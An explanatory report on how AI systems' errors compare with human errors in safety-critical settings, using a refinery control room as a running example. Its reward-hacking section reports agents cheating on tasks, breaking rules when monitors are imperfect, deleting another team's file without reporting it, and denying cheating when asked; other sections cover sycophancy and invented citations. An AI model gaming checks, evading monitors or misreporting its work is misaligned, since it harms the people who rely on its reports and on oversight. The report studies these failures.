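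Much of this improvement comes from broader knowledge rather than less guessing. Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right, and its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong, which is more than half of the questions it fails to get right. That share is only 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 8 per cent for LFM3-1.7B, a small model, so a model does not need wide knowledge to avoid guessing. However, *PhantomBench* (2026), which asked older models about concepts that do not exist, found that the models that declined those questions most often also tended to decline questions about real concepts.

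On the night of the alarm, an LLM might tell the crew about an invented manufacturer's bulletin on drift in this type of gauge. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested LLMs on programming questions with no valid answer and found that the largest models supported their inventions with version numbers, quotations from vendors' manuals and troubleshooting tables. Even the three models that hallucinated least showed any doubt in only 29 per cent of their hallucinations.

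The crew could ask whether the bulletin exists before asking what is in it. In *PhantomBench*, models described invented concepts 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what the concepts meant, but accepted them only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether the concepts existed. Having ordinary software look up every document and valve number in the plant's own records would be safer still.

People also invent explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice by the quality of the knit. They believed what they were saying. But an operator who made up a numbered bulletin would probably know it was false, and would risk being sacked.

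### Agreeing with the user

Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can teach a model to go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was sycophantic, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. The problem persists. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, puts the sycophancy rate of Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 17.0 per cent.

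A model can also please the user by leaving out a warning. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models business data in which two things rose or fell together, but which could not show that one caused the other. The models warned of this limit in 92 to 100 per cent of cases when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when asked for practical advice on the same data.

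Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the warning in 71 to 100 per cent of cases. Okumura concludes that the models had the ability but were not using it. That seems right, but the request also indicated which problem to look for, and a manager who has not thought of the problem will not make such a request.

If a control-room supervisor types, "That gauge is drifting again, isn't it?", an LLM might agree and supply reasons. Junior staff also defer to their superiors. On the runway at Tenerife in 1977, a flight engineer asked whether another aircraft was still in the way, the captain said it was not, and the engineer did not press the point. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines later spent years training crews to challenge their captains, but with an LLM, a designer can simply leave the supervisor's opinion out of the prompt.

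### Favouring a position, or text written by AI

The order of the options can affect an LLM's choice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that when GPT-4 compared two answers, it gave the same verdict in only 65 per cent of cases after their order was swapped. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the models in *CogBias* also favoured the first option in a list. People have position preferences as well. The shoppers with the identical stockings chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. An engineer can check an LLM for this bias by asking again with the order reversed, and can discard the answer if it changes.

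LLMs also tend to favour text written by LLMs. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, research papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by LLMs. The models chose the ones described by LLMs more often than human judges did. The models in Epoch AI's November tests also preferred their own work.

This could matter on the column if the field operator sends a rough note, "pump labouring, outlet warm?", while an automatic summary gives a polished explanation of why the gauge must be faulty. An LLM comparing the two might give the summary too much weight. People also favour their own team's work, but the field operator can come back and argue with them in person.

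### Accidental cues and unfamiliar conditions

A classifier learns whatever separates the categories in its training data, even if it has nothing to do with the cause. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from two sources. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from one source, a hospital, showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other. The network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so it could predict pneumonia partly from the source. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

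Suppose most of the real overfillings in the plant's records happened during start-ups, which the company always schedules for the daytime. A classifier trained on those records could learn that a high reading at night means a faulty gauge. It would do well when tested on old records, but would then classify the 3:40 alarm as a gauge fault. Operators also pick up false cues, but a colleague can ask them why the time of day would affect the level.

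Accidental cues are one reason that AI systems can fail suddenly under distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is used on. In *WILDS* (2021), a collection of tests by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, a network trained to detect tumours in tissue images was right 93 per cent of the time at the hospitals in its training data and 70 per cent at a new one. If the plant began processing a different crude oil, a classifier could fail in the same way while its output looked as confident as before. It has to divide its score among the categories it was trained on, so it might still report "gauge fault, 0.97".

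Distribution shift also describes the accident at Three Mile Island well, since the operators had trained for the opposite problem. But people at the scene can still notice that something is wrong, as the supervisor from the next shift eventually did.

Training on more varied data helps models handle unfamiliar cases. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared a standard image classifier with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Both recognised 76 per cent of objects in ordinary photographs. On drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions, the standard classifier fell to 38 per cent, while CLIP reached 89 per cent. Today's leading models learn from far more data than CLIP did, so fewer everyday cases are unfamiliar to them. Industrial faults such as flooded distillation columns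 are more likely to remain unfamiliar, because no comparable archive of them exists.

### Demographic bias

AI systems can work less well for some groups of people because of their training data. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. On average, the systems got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers, probably because they had been trained on too few recordings of Black Americans. Speech recognition has improved since, but a plant that uses it to transcribe radio calls should test it on its own staff with the pumps running. The software may write down the wrong valve when a person who couldn't understand the field operator would usually ask for a repeat.

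Bias can also come from the label, the quantity that a system learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that selected American patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. But hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated the Black patients as healthier. Removing this gap would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

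The program's bias came from people, who made the unequal spending decisions, but it was easier to correct than theirs. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the program's developer to include measures of health in the label, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

### Satisfying the check and missing the purpose

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards successful attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this training can produce solutions that score well but that nobody intended. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

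Penalties do not necessarily prevent an AI agent from breaking safety rules. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that receives a reward for finishing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. For example, an agent might finish 60 per cent of its tasks when it follows the rules and 95 per cent when it breaks them. If the reward is 1, the penalty is 2, and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the agent still earns more on average by breaking the rules.

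Following the rules: 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

Breaking the rules: 0.95 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.75

Training on these rewards favours breaking the rules. A monitor that caught one violation in five would reverse this, since breaking the rules would then be worth only 0.55. But Baum points out that more training can also make an agent better at escaping the monitor, which would lower the catch rate.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on what it calls ordinary tasks. Some of the results are below. Faisal (2026) reported those for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

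| Model | Runs with cheating, per cent |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

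The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It keeps the scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so the exact order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is not in doubt. The percentages are averages over situations that Gray Swan chose, and they don't account for how often such situations arise at work or how much harm the cheating would do, so 0.8 per cent cannot be used as a probability of failure on demand for a chemical plant.

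The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested earlier models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI calls such rates lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. Most of the models did not admit cheating when asked, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of whether it followed procedure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes the differences between models largely to training methods and not just to ability. If so, developers can reduce cheating without making their models weaker.

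Evidence from everyday use is more limited. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An LLM classified 6.0 per cent of them as reward hacking and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

An agent that manages the column's alarms might be rewarded for having few alarms open at the end of a shift. It could close them by fixing the causes or by marking them as instrument faults. If its instructions say to check the second gauge before closing an alarm, it might skip the check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) builds this shortcut, among others, into its test tasks. People respond to targets in much the same way. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes English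 hospitals that had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival and left some waiting outside in ambulances so that the clock would not start.

### Why these errors trouble safety engineers

A bulletin invented by a language model looks just like a real one, and the more fluent the model, the harder it is to tell them apart. Engineers prefer equipment whose failures are visible. Many plant gauges, for example, send a small current even when the reading is zero, so that a broken wire, which sends none, isn't mistaken for an empty column.

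An AI error may also be triggered by something that no person would notice or think important. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier classified it as a speed limit sign. Drivers would have taken the stickers for graffiti. An inspector who knows how people fail would not think to look for such triggers, and no test can cover them all.

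Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. Suppose 50 plants each develop the same unusual fault. If each crew has an independent one-in-ten chance of misdiagnosing it, about five crews will get it wrong. If all 50 plants instead rely on one model, and there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a blind spot for this fault, the expected number of misdiagnoses is still five, but the likely outcomes are none or 50. However, a single correction to the model can reach every plant at once.

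People also make things up, defer to their superiors and game their targets, so an AI system is not unfit for safety work merely because it sometimes does the same. But safeguards designed for people can't simply be applied to AI. Industries have spent decades building theirs around human failings, with licences, second signatures and training in how to contradict a captain, and fear of dismissal or injury also makes people more careful. An LLM has no licence to lose, though engineers can test it far more often than they could test any crew.

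The objection also doesn't settle whether people or AI models do these things more often. Gray Swan's table lists 20 models and no people, so it can't show whether a hurried engineer, asked to free space in the same shared store, would delete another team's file more or less often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

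## Does an AI system repeat its answers, and does it know when it is wrong?

AI agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Their stated confidence now matches their overall accuracy fairly well, but it is still a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Much of the evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested agents against criteria borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

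### Four criteria from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, robustness means that it keeps working when conditions change, and predictability means that it can predict when it is likely to fail. Safety covers how often the agent breaks the rules and how much harm that could do. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts all four and adds recoverability and governability for systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world.

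The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and has to change bookings without breaking company policy. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Wrong answer keys had made some models look overconfident when their answers were correct.

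Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of dates and other data, and made some of the agent's tools fail. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed | Four successes in five runs: (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 |
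| Calibration error | Group answers by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size | 60 answers at 90% confidence with 45 right, and 40 at 60% with 24 right: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 |
| Discrimination | Share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence; ties count half | Right answers at 90%, 80% and 60%, a wrong one at 70%: 2 of 3 pairs, or 0.67 |
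| Brier score | Mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if right and 0 if wrong | At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81 |

A consistency of 1 means that all runs of each task agree, and 0 means that the system succeeds on every task in half of its runs. Discrimination is 0.5 when confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration and poor discrimination both worsen the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the calibration error from 1, and do the same with the Brier score, so that higher is always better.

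### Two years of progress

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's results site, has a page for each model. The figures below come from *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| τ-bench result | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, per cent | 20.5 | 60.3 | 79.5 |
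| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Tasks with a broken rule, per cent | 64 | 5 | 6 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled, but consistency hardly changed. With five runs per task, these scores mean that two runs of the same task disagreed about 15 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Haiku and 11 per cent for GPT-5.5. Haiku scored well on consistency because it failed many tasks on every run. It was also a small, cheap model, so the table somewhat overstates the progress made in two years.

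Rabanser and colleagues conclude that rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. This fairly describes the results on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But it understates the improvement on τ-bench, where the overall score rose from 0.70 to 0.89, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to a perfect 1. The overall score is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was already close to its maximum in 2024, so it could hardly rise, and the average leaves out safety, which improved greatly.

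Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to predict on τ-bench because it allows only a limited set of actions, while GAIA uses the open web. Across runs, agents were more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task.

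The models coped well with failing tools but often did worse when the instructions were reworded. However, the test of failing tools was mild. The test software made a fifth of the calls fail, then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of success. All three retries would fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5 per cent of cases, so the agent had to handle a failure in only about 2 per cent of calls. The weakness with reworded instructions matters more in a control room, because an operator at 3:40 a.m. will not type carefully.

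### What 90 per cent means

If an agent has an independent 90 per cent chance of success on each run, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 59 per cent (0.9⁵), and its chance of succeeding ten times in a row is 35 per cent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, for a particular user's mix of tasks.

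Another agent might have the same 90 per cent accuracy because it always handles nine kinds of alarm correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its outcome consistency is 1, while the first agent's would be about 0.64. Engineers would usually prefer the second agent, because they can find the tenth kind of alarm in testing and route it to a person. But if nobody tests the tenth kind, the second agent will get every alarm of that kind wrong.

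### Why the same question gets different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly an LLM picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time, but it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chips divide up their sums. The crew's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server.

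Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the rest of the answer was different. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an account of the same problem by the software company Morph, gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

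Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition with 30 problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was only 1 point on a set of 500 problems, because changes in individual answers mostly cancel out in a large test. A crew responding to one alarm relies on a single answer, so there are no other answers to offset a change.

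Engineers can largely remove this variation. Calculating with more digits reduced the 9 points to zero, and software that always adds in the same order makes outputs identical. The second method took 42 seconds for a task that normally took 26, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A company that rents its model over the internet has less control, because the provider may replace the model without telling customers or changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out.

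Rounding can't explain all the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the ones they tested were still drawing tokens at random. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would be of limited help on the column, because a reading of 92.1 per cent could still lead to a different diagnosis from a reading of 92.2.

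### Do experts agree with themselves?

People also sometimes change their answers when they judge the same case twice. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89 per cent of their match decisions and 90 per cent of their non-match decisions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

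The variation is larger in harder cases. *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2017) had 49 pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They agreed with their own earlier reading 92 per cent of the time for invasive cancer but only 53 per cent for atypia, a borderline category. Agreement between different pathologists was lower, at 89 per cent for invasive cancer and 43 per cent for atypia. *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (Grimstad and Jørgensen, 2007) gave seven software professionals some tasks twice without telling them, and their two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average.

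Organisations tend to underestimate this noise. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters pricing the same risk typically differed by 55 per cent, although executives had expected a difference of about 10 per cent.

Matching prints and changing airline bookings are too different for the fingerprint examiners' 10 per cent and GPT-5.5's 11 per cent to show which is more consistent. A fair comparison would test both on the same cases. Researchers would have to wait months for people to forget a case before repeating it, but they could repeat it with an LLM straight away in a new session.

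### Confidence in people and in models

Doctors can stay confident even when their accuracy falls sharply. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (2013), Meyer, Payne and colleagues gave 118 doctors two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors got 55 per cent of the easier diagnoses right and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Forecasters can also be overconfident. Tetlock (2005) collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts for *Expert Political Judgment*. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and about 27 per cent of those they called certain did not.

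Weather forecasters do far better. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that rain fell about as often as American forecasters said it would. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, and have thousands of chances to adjust. A control-room operator may diagnose only a handful of serious upsets in a career, so there is little reason to expect operators to be as well calibrated.

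Early LLMs were overconfident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly overstate their confidence when asked to put it into words, and that tuning on human feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence was off by 67 percentage points on average (a calibration score of 0.33), while GPT-5.5's was off by 11. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

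An AI system can estimate its average accuracy more easily than it can identify which of its answers are wrong. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve particular problems and compared the replies with the results. The models agreed fairly well about which factual questions looked hard. But when one model said it could answer a question and another said it could not, their replies were almost no help in predicting which would do better, apart from reflecting that some models are better overall. Claude's assessment of itself matched Gemini's performance as well as it matched Claude's own. On questions that some models got right and others wrong, confidence had little relation to success.

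Rabanser and colleagues found somewhat more self-knowledge than Moran and Whiting did, possibly because they asked after the models had attempted the problem, when a model can review the errors it ran into. Moran and Whiting mostly asked beforehand.

A few researchers have asked people and LLMs to judge their own performance on the same tasks. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025), both predicted their scores on tasks such as trivia and sketch recognition, then estimated them again afterwards. Both were overconfident beforehand, but people's estimates usually became more accurate after the task. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 sketches out of 20, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated its score at over 14. Those models are now old, and there seems to be no formal comparison yet between people and the models of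 late 2026. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) mentions calls for more such comparisons.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

If an AI system could detect when it was likely to be wrong, it could hand those cases to a person, which engineers call deferral. The usual method is to hand over every case in which the system's confidence falls below a set threshold. How well this works depends mainly on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

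Suppose two models each diagnose 1,000 alarms and get 900 right. Model A gives 90 per cent confidence every time. Model B gives 99 per cent on 800 alarms, of which it gets 792 right, and 54 per cent on the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but discrimination is 0.50 for A and 0.90 for B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms handed to the operator | 200, chosen at random | The 200 with 54% confidence |
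| Model's errors on the 800 it keeps | 80 | 8 |
| Operator's errors, at one in ten | 20 | 20 |
| Total errors | 100 | 28 |

With Model A, the company pays an operator to review 200 alarms and still has 100 errors. With Model B, the review removes nearly three quarters of those errors. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because alarms that are hard for the model may also be hard for the operator. If the operator got 30 per cent of the reviewed alarms wrong, 68 errors would remain.

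Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. If a wrong diagnosis is 100 times as bad as a handover, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent. If it is well calibrated, that means whenever its confidence is below 99 per cent. If it is overconfident, engineers can use its test record to move the threshold, but this won't help if its confidence scores are poor at ranking which answers are more likely to be right.

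If GPT-5.5's confidence scores for successes and failures on τ-bench follow two bell curves of equal width, its discrimination of 0.72 means that handing over the least confident fifth of the tasks would cut the failure rate on the rest only from 20.5 to about 15 per cent. Perfect discrimination would cut it to 0.6 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers was about as useful as setting aside random ones for every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which improved only modestly. On GAIA, most models gained a little.

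### Would a better model make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the jobs agents do, and that different software around the models could have changed the results. An LLM judged the rule violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures was partly subjective. None of the scores is a probability of failure on demand. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

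Rabanser and colleagues also argue that reliability needs separate measures because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is perfectly consistent and can correctly report 100 per cent confidence. Claude Fable 5.2's 82 per cent on Epoch AI's own work suggests that models are still far from that point.

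Consistency is also not always desirable. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against forcing LLMs to be deterministic. An engineer who uses an LLM to look for hazards may want a different list each time, because a second list can include something the first one missed. But the engineer would want the response to a high-level alarm to be the same every time.

The objection gets stronger as models improve, at least for consistency. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time must score at least 0.96 on outcome consistency, so the measure would barely distinguish between such models. But one failure in 100 is still four times the rate allowed for the column's automatic shutdown, so the most useful thing to know about the model becomes whether it can flag that one case. That also becomes harder to test, because 1,000 test alarms would produce only about ten failures.

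## What do direct comparisons in medicine and driving show?

Some of the best direct comparisons between people and AI systems come from medicine and driving, where researchers can count many cases and estimate the harm in each. In several of these comparisons, the AI did better on average. That does not settle whether AI should make the decisions, because an average does not show who gets hurt or how badly.

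### Medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) measured how often medical advice from AI could seriously harm a patient if a doctor simply followed it. The researchers started with 100 questions that Stanford doctors had sent electronically to specialists, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered the details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case that should not change the advice, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

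In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs.

To grade such answers, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, about 42 per case and 4,249 in total. Three physicians each rated every action independently from 1 to 9.

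| Rating | What the doctor should do | Potential harm from getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Take the action | Omission: severe, moderate or mild |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Either choice is defensible | None counted |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Avoid the action | Commission: mild, moderate or severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. An LLM matched each answer to the list, and its matches agreed with those of physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

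The main comparison covered 20 LLMs and four medical AI tools that search reference sources before answering. The systems made potentially severely harmful errors in between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases, and the four medical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Every system also did worse on the variations, although the right advice had not changed.

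Wu and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as rates of real clinical events. The percentages do not show that AI advice severely harms up to a quarter of patients, because no patient received treatment based on these answers. A doctor might have added the missing test or ordered it at the next visit, and some patients would have come to no harm without it. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The scores are more useful for comparing systems, since all of them faced the same cases and grader.

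The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing. It could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than any of the LLMs.

### Doctors on the same cases

The same study includes a randomised experiment with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two using ordinary references without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The score combined precision (*P*), the share of an answer's recommendations that the experts approved, with recall (*R*), the share of the approved actions that the answer included:

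F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

An answer with a precision of 0.9 that covered only half of the approved actions would score 0.64. Moderate errors counted 8 times as much as mild ones, and severe errors 24 times as much.

Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the chat window, and those who did use it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. They often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced a higher score than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 achieved, so each had good recommendations that the other lacked. This is a calculation, though, and no physician worked that way. Accepting every suggestion would also be a bad habit, since doctors sometimes follow AI advice that is wrong.

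The gap between physicians and AI probably overstates the difference in medical judgement. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may take for granted and not write down, whereas an LLM can produce a complete list in seconds. The physicians were also generalists answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the experiment does not show how AI compares with specialists. Comparing AI with generalists is still appropriate for patients who have to wait months for a specialist, because they will get a generalist's plan in the meantime.

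### Accuracy and dangerous errors

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 LLMs on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and separated dangerous mistakes from harmless ones. A radiologist had labelled each wrong option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. The models answered under several conditions, including with no outside information, with one search of a medical reference site, and with a longer, multi-step search.

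| Condition | Right answers, % | Dangerous errors, % | Dangerous errors made with high confidence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside information | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| One search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Search in several steps | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Correct explanation supplied | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The longer search gave more correct answers than the single search, but it also made dangerous errors slightly more often and confident errors noticeably more often. A hospital choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the riskier system.

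The title overstates the divergence. In the last row, dangerous errors fell steeply when accuracy rose steeply. Dangerous errors made up between 40 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers in all four rows, so accuracy was a fair guide to large differences in safety but a poor guide to small ones. The last row is an ideal case that no hospital could reproduce, because clinicians who knew the right answers wrote the explanations. The models were ones that a hospital could run on its own computers, and some were very small, so the rates do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

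The dangerous errors were concentrated in a small share of the questions. Without outside information, 33 of the 34 models made a dangerous error on the worst question, and more than half did so on each of the worst 15. Those 15 questions made up 7.5 per cent of the test but produced at least a third of all the dangerous errors.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

A trial can show what happens to patients, which written cases cannot. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, an AI system assigned each X-ray to one radiologist or two and helped them spot suspicious areas.

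Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. With or without AI, about 1.5 per cent of healthy women received a false alarm. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from 35 per cent fewer cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase, and the result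 met that standard.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 and 52,872 women. Together with the rates above, these imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. So the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers were probably slow-growing and would otherwise have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them did not help the patient. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

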